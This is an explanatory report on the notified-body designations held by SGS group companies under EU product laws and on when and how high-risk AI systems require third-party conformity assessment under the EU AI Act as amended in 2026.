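# SGS as a notified body under EU product law and its position under the EU AI Act

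## What a notified body does, and which SGS companies are notified

SGS is a Swiss testing, inspection and certification group with over 100,000 staff and, by its own count, more than 2,500 laboratories and other sites in 115 countries. Manufacturers hire it to check their products and factories. Most of this work is ordinary private business, but some has legal force in the European Union because several of SGS's European companies are notified bodies. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under a specific EU law before they go on sale. Medical devices are the best-known case. Some high-risk AI systems will need the same kind of assessment under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which follows the pattern of older product law.

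### Who decides that a product conforms

Every product with a CE mark should have gone through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the legal requirements before sale. The manufacturer, rather than a public authority, runs the assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the mark on the product. In many cases no one outside the company looks at the technical file.

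Manufacturers usually assess machinery themselves and need a notified body only in exceptional cases, according to *IFA test and certification body for products and for partial tests*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV). Medical products get more outside scrutiny under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood. Both regulations sort devices into four risk classes. The class determines whether the manufacturer must bring in a notified body before affixing the mark, as the European Commission explained when it proposed revising the regulations.

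Legal requirements tend to be broad. The law may require a device to protect personal data without specifying how, and standards supply the method. A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the Commission's request. Once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

Under some laws, that presumption also determines who assesses a product. Since 1 August 2025, many wireless devices have had to meet cybersecurity requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive (RED), which the EN 18031 standards cover. The Commission accepted these standards only with restrictions. SGS's *RED cybersecurity requirements mandatory on 1 August 2025* (2025) explains that if a restriction applies to a product, the manufacturer can't assess it alone and must involve a notified body.

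EU law sorts the procedures into modules, each with a letter. In module A the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In module B a notified body examines the design of a product type and issues a certificate for it. In module H the notified body audits the manufacturer's whole quality system, from design to final testing. A member state authorises a body for particular modules, so anyone checking a claim about a body's authorisation needs to know which modules it covers.

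### Accreditation and designation

Before a company becomes a notified body, a national accreditation body may examine whether it is competent to do the work. The notifying authority, which acts for the member state, decides whether to designate the company. Accreditation can support a designation but does not replace one. After designating a company, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and this step is the formal notification. Authorities send notifications through Nando, the Commission's public database, according to *Notification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, ERA.

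SGS Fimko, the group's company in Helsinki, was accredited by the Finnish accreditation service FINAS in July 2013. On 13 August, Valvira, then the medical regulator, designated it as a notified body for medical devices, a decision that SGS (2013) described as "partly based on" the accreditation. A company can also be accredited for some time before it is designated. Intertek (2025), a competitor of SGS, announced in December 2025 that its German company had gained accreditation "to become a Notified Body" under the EU's new Machinery Regulation. The accreditation was evidence of competence, but Intertek still lacked the authority to issue certificates under that law.

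Company announcements often confuse accreditation with notification. SGS (2023), for example, described an extension of its radio equipment role as "accreditation by the European Commission as a Notified Body". Member states decide which bodies to notify, and the Commission publishes the list.

A designation belongs to one legal entity, under one law, with a stated scope, and that entity's sister companies cannot use it. Before Brexit, the Commission warned that the authorisations of notified bodies in the UK would expire on 29 March 2019 if the UK and the EU reached no agreement. SGS therefore made sure it had a corresponding body inside the EU for each of its British ones, and SGS Fimko took on explosion protection, protective equipment and measuring instruments (SGS, 2019).

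The scope of a designation can be just as limiting. In February 2025 Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, extended SGS Fimko's designation under the MDR to cover more types of device, according to Fimea's *Extension to the scope of the Finnish notified body* (2025). Until then, SGS Fimko could not assess those devices under the MDR, even though it was already a notified body under that law.

The European Commission's public guide, *Notified bodies*, explains that these bodies may serve clients inside or outside the EU, and that manufacturers may choose any body with the right designation. Notified bodies must be independent and impartial, and employ people who know the products in question.

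### The register

SGS Fimko Oy, number 0598, has the longest list of designations. SGS (2025) counted 11 in Finland when the company added the IVDR in October 2025. The count had risen to 12 by 30 July 2026, when SGS published *Notified Body Status Under EU Battery Regulation (EU) 2023/1542 for Finland* (2026). SGS's Taiwanese branch had announced the battery designation a month earlier. That announcement (SGS, 2026) also said, as the July one did not, that Fimko had completed a further audit for carbon footprint and recycled content, and that the corresponding authorisation would follow "in due course". A battery maker who needs an assessment in either area should therefore check that the authorisation has been granted.

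The medical designations are the best documented because Fimea publishes its own notices. Fimko's first designation under the MDR appeared in Nando on 9 January 2021. SGS (2021) said it followed years of tough assessment by authorities from several countries. Fimea (2025) confirmed the IVDR designation on the day it appeared in Nando.

The group's other medical notified body is SGS Belgium NV in Antwerp, number 1639. SGS (2021) announced the company's MDR designation in November 2021, and SGS (2025) gave 23 April 2025 as the date of its IVDR designation. SGS says in its *EU Medical Devices Regulations Information Center* that the Belgian company may certify "all types of medical devices", but refers readers to Nando for the exact scope, and the Nando entry is the one to rely on. Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, lists both companies and no other SGS company in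 its August *TEAM NB Member List* (2026).

Another SGS company, SGS-TÜV Saar GmbH in Germany, appears in a selection of notified bodies for explosion protection in *Welche Konformitätsbewertungsstellen gibt es in Europa?*, a guide from BG RCI, the accident insurer for Germany's chemical and raw materials industries.

| Company | Number | Law | Published scope | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
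| SGS Fimko Oy, Helsinki | 0598 | MDR | Medical devices; wider range since 2025 | In Nando 9 January 2021; extension 22 February 2025 | SGS, Fimea |
| SGS Fimko Oy | 0598 | IVDR | In vitro diagnostics; details in Nando | 21 October 2025 | Fimea |
| SGS Fimko Oy | 0598 | RED | Includes the cybersecurity requirements, Article 3(3)(d), (e) and (f) | Extension December 2023 | SGS |
| SGS Fimko Oy | 0598 | Batteries Regulation | All battery categories; modules D1 (quality assurance of production) and G (checks on single units) | Announced 29 June and 30 July 2026 | SGS, SGS |
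| SGS Fimko Oy | 0598 | Explosion protection, protective equipment, measuring instruments | Details in Nando | Early 2019 | SGS |
| SGS Fimko Oy | 0598 | Electromagnetic compatibility | Details in Nando | Current in July 2026 | SGS |
| SGS Belgium NV, Antwerp | 1639 | MDR | Medical devices; details in Nando | Announced November 2021 | SGS |
| SGS Belgium NV | 1639 | IVDR | In vitro diagnostics; details in Nando | 23 April 2025 | SGS |
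| SGS-TÜV Saar GmbH, Germany | 1637 | Explosion protection | Details in Nando | Undated list | BG RCI |

The table omits machinery, although SGS claims to be a notified body for it. On its AI Act services page, *EU AI Act Compliance & Assurance Services*, SGS calls itself a notified body under several EU regulations, "including MDR, IVDR, RED and the Machinery Regulation". It does not list the AI Act. The first three claims are correct, but two separate SGS companies hold those designations, one in Finland and one in Belgium. SGS does not name a company for the Machinery Regulation, and the holder and scope of that designation remain unconfirmed.

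There are at least two candidates. An undated list of SGS Fimko's roles from SGS includes "MD" next to "MDD", the old Medical Device Directive, so "MD" presumably means the Machinery Directive, the law that the new regulation replaces. SGS's *Machinery Functional Safety*, also undated, claims notified status under the same old directive for whole machines and for safety components. It names no company either, but it refers to German workplace safety ordinances, which may point to the German business. (SGS Turkey advertised a role under the directive too, in a 2010 report by CHEManager (2010).)

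A designation under the directive is not a designation under the regulation, so none of this shows which SGS companies, if any, are notified under the regulation. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that manufacturers must use the directive until 19 January 2027 and the regulation from the next day. According to SGS's *Get Ready for EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2025), six categories of high-risk machinery will need a notified body. The services SGS offers there are preparatory: gap analysis, training and help with documents. A manufacturer of machinery in one of those categories should get the name and notified body number of the SGS company in writing before signing a contract.

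SGS United Kingdom Limited can be mistaken for an EU notified body because its four-digit number, 0120, looks like the others. The British government's register entry, *SGS United Kingdom Limited* (2024), lists its status as "Approved body" and "NI Notified body". The first is a role under UK law, for the UKCA mark. The second concerns Northern Ireland, and a certificate from a UK body under that status does not give access to the EU market. SGS (2025) correctly distinguishes these roles in its own summary, which lists the companies in Belgium and Finland as notified bodies and 0120 for the UKCA mark only.

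### How scarce the role is

The small number of notified bodies under the IVDR suggests how hard these designations are to get. The regulation entered into force in May 2017 and has applied since May 2022, yet SGS Belgium became only its 16th notified body in April 2025, according to Medtech Insight's *Italy’s IMQ And Belgium’s SGS Named 15th and 16th IVDR Notified Bodies*. SGS Fimko, the second SGS company to be designated under the IVDR, followed six months later. That brought the EU total to 19, according to Fimea, with four in Germany, three in Finland, two each in Italy and the Netherlands, and eight in the rest of the Union.

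The number can also go down. Medtech Insight reported in the same story that Ireland's NSAI had been "reinstated" on the list, so it must have dropped off at some point. A manufacturer who relied on an old announcement could have missed NSAI's absence from the list.

SGS uses the shortage of notified bodies to market its services. In October 2025 it told diagnostics makers that it stood ready to "fast-track" their applications "in a world with few" such bodies. SGS may well have the capacity to do so, but a buyer can't tell from the shortage alone how long an application will take. The shortage does suggest that when a new EU law depends on notified bodies, it can take years to have enough of them, even when experienced firms want the work.

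### Three kinds of cybersecurity work

SGS sells cybersecurity assessment under several names, and the certificates have quite different legal weight.

SGS does its work under the RED as a notified body. SGS Fimko's extension of December 2023 covers three requirements: a device must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must guard against fraud. FINAS (2026) renewed or updated the supporting accreditation in a decision of 25 March, valid until 30 May 2028. The document lists all three requirements under module H, the audit of the full quality system.

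However, the FINAS document lists only module H. SGS's *EU Harmonizes EN 18031 Standards* (2025) offers an EU type certificate for the same requirements, and type examination is module B. Module B's absence is unsurprising, because the document covers the certification of management systems and accreditors normally handle product certification under another standard. But a client who wants a type certificate should check the Nando entry for module B, since the module H accreditation doesn't prove that SGS is notified for it.

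SGS also offers the SGS Cybersecurity Mark, a private mark for devices that pass its assessment. The mark is easy to confuse with a RED notified-body certificate, partly because SGS promoted both in a single announcement in November 2025. Only the certificate counts as a notified body's assessment under EU law.

The newer Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the security of hardware and software generally. It has required manufacturers to report security incidents since 11 September 2026 and applies in full from 11 December 2027. SGS's *Cyber Resilience in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that outside assessment is compulsory for the upper product categories, which include firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors, smart meter gateways and smart cards.

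SGS's *Protecting Every Connection* (July 2026) does not claim that SGS is a notified body under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). It advertises a "CRA 'Ready' Assessment" to prepare manufacturers for "official Notified Body (NB) certification". Any consultancy could offer such an assessment. SGS's position may have changed since July. The system for notifying CRA bodies was only due to start working during 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, and the first European standard supporting the law was published on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The July document is therefore weak evidence of SGS's status in December, which still needs to be checked.

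Brightsight, a security laboratory that SGS owns, does a third kind of work, evaluating chips, devices and software against certification schemes. In October 2024 Brightsight (2024) announced that it could also issue certificates under one of these schemes, SESIP, a method for evaluating the platforms inside connected devices. GlobalPlatform, the industry association behind SESIP, recognised Brightsight after Spain's accreditation body, ENAC, had accredited it. ENAC's register will show whether that accreditation, number 220/C-PR490, is still in force.

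No member state designates a company for that SESIP role, so a SESIP certificate is not a notified body's certificate, however rigorous the testing. The same is true of the evaluation against CRA requirements that Brightsight offers, according to SGS's *Update on Developments Relating to the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). A manufacturer can put the results in its technical file, but if the law requires a notified body, the manufacturer still needs one.

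### Checking a claim in Nando

A maker of baby monitors who hears that "SGS is a notified body for cybersecurity" should ask SGS which legal entity will sign the certificate and what its four-digit number is, then search Nando for that number. The entity should be SGS Fimko Oy, number 0598. If the contract names a different SGS company, the designation does not cover that company.

A body like Fimko has a separate notification for each law, so the maker next checks for an entry under Directive 2014/53/EU, the RED. An entry under a related law doesn't count, nor does one under a law that has since been replaced. For example, a manufacturer who needs a body notified under the Machinery Regulation can't rely on a designation under the Machinery Directive.

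The entry gives the body's scope, which is the products, and often the particular requirements, that it may assess. For the baby monitor, the scope must cover Article 3(3)(e), on personal data, and probably (d) as well. For medical devices, the scope is a list of codes for types of device and technology, with any conditions or limits next to them. A maker of diagnostic software should check that the list includes the code for software, because a press release that mentions only "medical devices" doesn't specify which types are covered.

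Finally, the maker needs to check that the entry covers the procedure it plans to use, such as module B for a type certificate or module H for an audit of the quality system. The entry lists procedures by module or by the annex of the law that contains the module. When the certificate arrives, its company name, number, law and procedure should all match the entry.

The number beside a CE mark is a poorer guide. It appears when a notified body is involved in the production stage, as with the "CE 1639" that SGS Belgium's medical clients use. A radio product with only a type certificate carries a CE mark with no number, so it looks the same as one that the manufacturer assessed alone.

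## When a high-risk AI system needs a notified body

The AI Act requires a notified body for only some high-risk systems. A tool that ranks job applicants and software that looks for lung tumours on CT scans are both high-risk, but only the maker of the tumour software will need a notified body. The maker of the ranking tool carries out the conformity assessment alone. Articles 6 and 43 of the Act account for the difference. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended both articles and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that shows the changes.

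A provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) first checks whether the system is high-risk under Article 6. If it is, Article 43 determines who assesses it.

### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Under the omnibus, a feature that only assists users, saves time or adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, an AI system that shortens waiting times would normally not be a safety component, but one that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be.

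Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can claim an exception if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. The provider must still document that judgement and register the system.

Some systems meet both descriptions, such as a medical device that recognises emotions. If the product law is listed in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in that law.

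The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. A provider that has put a system on the market by the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

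### Biometrics and the other listed uses

Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometrics can involve a notified body. The category covers remote identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, as well as emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric traits. It doesn't cover a phone that checks whether a face belongs to its owner.

The provider of a biometric system has a choice if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking. It can assess the system itself under Annex VI of the Act or use a notified body under Annex VII. The choice disappears if the standards and specifications don't exist, or if the provider has applied only part of them, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain. In that case Annex VII is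 compulsory. (When the user is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.)

The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment if the provider built the biometric system on its own general-purpose AI model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The provider then applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body designated under the AI Act. The Commission's draft said only that it "may" do so. BSI (2026), a British certification group that competes with SGS, had asked for a more predictable role.

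In the other seven areas, providers assess their own systems. The Act's recitals justify this on the grounds that professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, while hiring and credit tools pose a different kind of risk. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses by delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted in the main law. Until then, SGS can sell an audit to the maker of a recruitment tool, but the AI Act doesn't require one.

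### The product laws SGS works under

Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU is to write corresponding requirements into the product laws.

The MDR and IVDR are in Section A and are likely to be the main source of AI Act work for SGS. According to SGS Fimko's *CE marking of medical devices*, any medical device above class I must go to a notified body, so AI software in those classes meets the third-party condition in Article 6.

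This could change. The Commission published a proposal to revise both regulations on 16 December 2025, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. BSI says the idea of moving product laws from Section A to Section B came from the debate over that reform. In September 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, warned of a "sector exit" for medical devices in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*. It later repeated its criticism of AI Act exemptions in a statement on the EU health committee's position. BSI and the TÜV companies earn money from assessments, so they have an interest in keeping the present arrangement. A move to Section B would not in itself end a notified body's role in assessing imaging software. But the AI requirements would then have to come through the MDR, and their content would depend on what the EU wrote into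 it.

Radio equipment is also in Section A, but the omnibus leaves little of it in the high-risk category. Under the RED, a manufacturer can always assess electrical safety itself. A third party can be compulsory only for the use of radio spectrum and for certain extra requirements, such as cybersecurity. The new Article 6(1c) excludes products from the high-risk category if they need a third party solely because of risks other than health and safety. Its examples are spectrum and interference, but on a plain reading it also covers privacy and fraud. A baby monitor with an AI cry detector may therefore need a cybersecurity certificate from SGS Fimko without being high-risk under the AI Act. Equipment that must support access to the emergency services could still be high-risk.

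Explosion protection and personal protective equipment, two of SGS Fimko's older designations, remain in Section A. A respirator with an AI-controlled air supply, for example, would need a notified body because the law on protective equipment requires one for products that protect against the most serious risks. Both fields are likely to be small markets for AI, at least at first.

The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. By 2 August 2028, the Commission's delegated acts must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But some machine learning systems will need a notified body from January 2027, when the rest of the regulation starts to apply, even if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. Two of the regulation's six categories of machinery with compulsory outside assessment concern safety functions that rely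 on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. Notified bodies may therefore have to assess these systems for about 18 months before the specific AI requirements exist. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that the manufacturer trained once and froze before sale.

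The Batteries Regulation is not in Annex I, so SGS Fimko's newest designation brings it no AI Act work. The same is true of its designations for measuring instruments and electromagnetic compatibility.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) isn't in Annex I either, but it can shorten an AI assessment. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its CRA declaration of conformity covers them. The presumption doesn't cover accuracy, data quality or human oversight. Makers of medical software can't use it, since the CRA excludes devices that fall under the MDR or IVDR.

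### When standards replace the notified body

Makers of toys, radio equipment and some boats can do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Article 43(3) of the AI Act keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements, including those on data quality and human oversight.

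Jacobs and colleagues argue that an AI product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment. They acknowledge that a strict reading of Article 6 would exclude such products, since the law arguably doesn't "require" a third party that the manufacturer can avoid. But they argue that this reading would leave the condition about standards in Article 43 with nothing to apply to. The final text supports them by providing that high-risk status doesn't affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, which only makes sense if a product can be high-risk and still be self-assessed.

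The effect on demand for SGS's services will vary by market. The MDR and IVDR offer no such exemption, so medical AI will continue to need notified bodies even as AI standards are published. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, new biometric systems will need outside assessment, but many providers will be able to do without it once the standards are available. Demand for biometric assessments could therefore be highest in the first years and then fall.

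### What the notified body examines

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the AI system and audits the provider's quality management system against Article 17 of the Act, which requires documented procedures for design, testing, data, risk and changes.

The notified body then examines the technical documentation. The provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data sets where the examination requires it. The notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have failed. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically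 and may test the system again during these audits.

Providers of biometric systems go through this whole procedure. For a product in Section A, the notified body follows the product law and adds parts of Annex VII. The original Act added the provisions on data sets, tests and models, but not the quality audit. The Commission's omnibus proposal added the quality audit, but not those provisions. BSI objected that notified bodies would "no longer be allowed to review or test datasets", so that bias or gaps in the data might go undetected. Jacobs and colleagues expected a smaller effect, in which testing the AI system would no longer be mandatory where the product law relied on quality audits alone.

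The European Parliament and Council kept the provisions on data and models and added the quality audit and the later surveillance. BSI had asked for four passages of Annex VII to be restored, and all four are in the final Article 43(3).

### From classification to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks possible lung tumours on CT scans for a radiologist to review. The software is itself a medical device, so the company doesn't have to decide whether it is a safety component. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause more serious harm. All three classes require a notified body, so the software is high-risk under Article 6(1), and the AI Act's requirements will apply to it from 2 August 2028.

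The company checks in Nando that SGS Fimko's scope covers this type of software and sends an inquiry. According to *10 Steps to CE-Mark* (Kalakutskiy, 2024), a presentation by a business development manager at SGS Germany, SGS Fimko first asks for a quality management certificate under ISO 13485, the medical device standard, or an application for one. SGS Fimko won't issue an MDR certificate without ISO 13485 certification, although the MDR doesn't require it.

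The company fills out two questionnaires and gets a non-binding offer within one to two weeks. It then submits draft technical documentation, which SGS reviews in three to four weeks before making a binding offer. SGS audits the quality system in two stages, assesses the technical file and has a clinician review it. A successful applicant gets an EU certificate valid for up to five years. SGS returns every 12 months and makes at least one unannounced visit during that period.

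Kalakutskiy's presentation doesn't cover the AI Act, but Article 43(3) makes the AI assessment part of the same procedure. If SGS Fimko is allowed to do that work by then, its auditors would check the company's AI procedures with the rest of its quality system. Its technical reviewers might ask whether the training scans came from enough hospitals and types of scanner, and how often the software misses small tumours in women or older patients. If the answers were poor, they could request new tests or, in the worst case, refuse the certificate until the company retrained the model. If the company passes, it signs the declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark and SGS Fimko's number on the software.

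Fees for the medical part vary considerably. SGS Belgium's *Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities Under the MDR (2017/745)* lists €2,700 for an application and at least €3,200 a year to maintain a certificate. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities (EUR)* (2026) lists €6,048 for an application and a yearly charge of €2,520 to €10,584. Audits and technical review cost extra. SGS Fimko has its own price list and makes individual offers, so these figures are only a guide for the company.

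BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) gives a rough idea of what the AI part costs. The prices are BSI's, not SGS's, and BSI published them in October 2025 while it was still working towards its own AI designation. An existing client pays €3,265 to apply, and a new one with up to ten sites pays €6,535. The quality audit costs €2,390 a day. The review of documentation, data sets and models costs €4,356 a day, with a minimum of three days. For example, an existing client would pay €21,113 if it needed two days of auditing and the minimum three days of review, plus yearly fees starting at €2,720. These fees cover the full Annex VII procedure, so a combined medical and AI assessment could cost less, while a complicated model or a poor technical file would raise the price.

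### Do product-law procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, think the EU was wrong to rely on procedures from older product laws. Legislators chose most of those procedures before anyone expected AI in the products. A one-time examination of a product type may work well for a helmet, but it reveals little about a model that changes with new data or makes errors that are hard to predict. They think an assessor must also examine how the company monitors the system and responds when its performance declines.

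The European Parliament and Council argue that the arrangement avoids duplication. The AI Act, they say, covers AI-specific risks, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, in addition to those product law already covers, and a manufacturer can deal with both in one quality system. This is a good argument for medical devices. Auditors already visit the imaging company every year, and under a separate AI procedure they or a competitor would have to review much of the same file again.

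The final Article 43(3) also addresses much of the criticism. Jacobs and colleagues, writing about the Commission's proposal, wanted a compulsory assessment of both the organisation and the AI system. The proposal lacked this combination, but the final article provides for both, even when the product law itself involves no quality audit.

The objection to the way the Act classifies products still stands. If a product law doesn't require third-party assessment, adding AI to the product doesn't change that, even if the AI makes it more dangerous. The starkest example is custom-made medical devices. Most of these don't need a notified body, so AI in them falls outside the high-risk category, even in class III, unless the device is an implant. The gap is probably small today, because a custom-made device is made for a single patient on prescription, and ordinary imaging software doesn't qualify.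 It could grow if personalised medical software becomes common. The Machinery Regulation shows that the EU can close such gaps by naming machine learning in the product law, but most of the laws in Section A have no comparable clause.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts specifying where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for Section A products, including those on data, human oversight and quality management. It may limit them only where the product law gives equal or better protection. For the imaging software, the Commission may have to decide whether the MDR's requirement for clinical evidence protects patients at least as well as the AI Act's rules on training data. This is not obvious, because good overall results in a clinical study can hide poor results for a group of patients who were rare in the training scans.

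## What SGS needs before it can assess AI under the AI Act

On 30 November 2026, SGS's AI Act services page still listed no designation under the Act. SGS would have good reason to advertise one there, so it probably didn't have one. It may have a pending application or an accreditation that the page doesn't mention, but neither is confirmed.

A buyer can check whether SGS Fimko is authorised to assess AI under the AI Act in the public list of notified bodies that the Commission must keep. The number next to a CE mark doesn't show this because each notified body has a single number for all the laws it works under, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*, part of its online edition of the Act. A medical device would therefore carry the same number, 0598, whether or not SGS Fimko had the authority to assess the AI inside it.

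An SGS company can get the authority to assess AI by applying for designation under the AI Act. For a limited time, it may also be able to use a designation it already holds, such as SGS Fimko's under the MDR.

### Applying for designation

A company applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. According to the European Commission's *Article 29*, the application describes the assessments the company wants to carry out, the modules it would use and the types of AI it claims to be competent in. The company adds an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise must provide other documents showing that it meets the requirements for notified bodies. SGS Fimko could also submit the documents behind its existing designations to speed up the process.

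The European Commission's *Article 31* lists the requirements. Some, such as liability insurance and confidentiality, should be routine for a company that already certifies medical devices, but the rules on independence and competence are harder to meet.

Under Article 31(4), a notified body must be independent of the AI provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Article 31(5) bars the body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI. It also bars consultancy that might conflict with their independence, which matters for SGS because the group sells AI services as well as certification.

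A notified body may use outside experts, but Article 31(10) and (11) require it to have enough expertise of its own to judge their work. It must also have permanent access to technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. For the lung tumour software, SGS Fimko would need someone who could tell, for example, whether scans of the same patient had ended up in both the training and the test data, which a reviewer with long experience of medical software may never have had to check.

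### The scope codes

A designation covers only certain types of AI. The European Parliament and Council listed these types in a new Annex XIV and gave each one a code. AIP codes refer to the product law, AIB codes to the three kinds of biometric system, and AIH codes to the technology.

An assessor of the lung tumour software would need AIP 0111 (AI under the MDR) and AIH 0204 (machine learning that processes images and video). If the software also used a generative model to draft the radiologist's report, the assessor would presumably need AIH 0301 as well. The assessor's MDR designation must still cover the software as a medical device.

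The European Commission based the technology codes on the equipment and professional skills an assessor needs. Its presentation to member states, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), gave the example of symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and needs only standard servers. General-purpose AI can require large clusters of graphics processors. A notified body well equipped for image recognition might therefore not qualify to assess a medical chatbot.

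### Which authority decides

Finland's AI supervision law, *Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2025), divides the role of notifying authority among four public bodies. It entered into force on 1 January 2026. The table shows how this division applies to biometrics and to SGS Fimko's existing designations under Section A laws.

| Field | Scope code | Finnish notifying authority |
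|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | AIP 0111 | Fimea |
| In vitro diagnostics | AIP 0112 | Fimea |
| Radio equipment | AIP 0106 | Traficom, the transport and communications agency |
| Explosion protection | AIP 0105 | Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment |
| Protective equipment | AIP 0109 | Ministry of Social Affairs and Health |
| Biometric systems | AIB 0201 to 0203 | Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment |

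Under the same law, FINAS, the accreditation service, certifies that applicants meet Article 31. SGS Fimko would therefore probably go to FINAS first, even though the EU rules allow an application without accreditation. Finnish law would also hold SGS Fimko's assessors criminally liable as public officials when they carry out a notified body's official tasks. For police, immigration and asylum systems, the Data Protection Ombudsman, a public supervisor, takes the place of a notified body.

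SGS Fimko's existing fields fall under all four authorities, but it shouldn't need four applications. Under the amended Article 28, a body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once, and its AI Act designation then applies to all of them. Finland published its law more than six months before the omnibus, and the law doesn't specify which authority should handle an application that covers several fields. SGS Fimko would have to ask the authorities about this before applying.

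The omnibus also introduced a "single application", which lets a company seek designation under the AI Act and a product law together, with one combined assessment. Existing notified bodies can use it to add designation under the AI Act. BSI welcomed the idea because it could shorten designation times and bring more notified bodies into AI work sooner.

But the single application is available only if the product law also provides for it. In December 2025 the European Commission said it was considering including such a provision in amendments to some product laws. Unless the MDR gains one, SGS Fimko will have to apply separately for medical AI, although it can reuse its MDR documents.

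The Finnish authority's notification would list the procedures and types of AI that SGS Fimko may assess. The AI Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 30 Notification procedure*, gives the Commission and other member states two weeks to object to a notification backed by an accreditation certificate. SGS Fimko could start work if none of them objected in that time.

Other SGS companies may have to wait longer. Belgium, home of the group's second medical notified body, had not appointed a notifying authority for the AI Act by 17 June 2026, according to a survey of member states by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Germany, home of SGS-TÜV Saar, had a bill that would give the role to the Federal Network Agency, but parliament had not yet passed it.

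### The temporary power for existing notified bodies

Article 43(3) allows a quicker start. A body notified under a Section A law may assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers if its notifying authority has checked it against Article 31(4), (5), (10) and (11), the rules on independence and competence described above. The authority has to make this check as part of the body's notification under the product law.

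When the omnibus was still a proposal, the European Commission explained that a notified body must ask its existing authority to check that it meets the additional AI requirements. It doesn't need a designation under the AI Act or a new one under the product law. For medical AI, SGS Fimko would ask Fimea, which already designates and supervises Finland's medical notified bodies.

Fimea first designated SGS Fimko under the MDR in January 2021, more than three years before the AI Act became law, so it can't have checked SGS Fimko's knowledge of the Act's requirements then. It could have done so when it extended the MDR designation in February 2025 or added the IVDR that October, but whether it did is unconfirmed. A manufacturer should ask SGS Fimko for written evidence of a check.

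It is also unclear how long the power lasts. Recital 18 of the omnibus, in the introduction explaining the law's purpose, describes a power to assess AI "for 18 months from 27 July 2026". That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the AI requirements for medical devices and other Annex I products start to apply. Article 43(3) doesn't say when the power ends, but it requires the notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

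If the recital is right, SGS Fimko could use the power only for assessments made before the requirements become compulsory. It would need a full designation to continue these assessments after January 2028. Annex XIV supports this reading because its introduction reserves AI Act assessments for bodies designated under the Act.

The other reading is that 28 January 2028 is only a deadline for applying. A notified body that applied in time could continue its assessments while it waited for a decision, including after 2 August 2028. This fits the wording of Article 43(3) better, and under EU case law a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. It would also give the power a clearer purpose, because notified bodies could use it when manufacturers needed them. But the article doesn't cover what happens if an authority rejects the application or takes years to decide.

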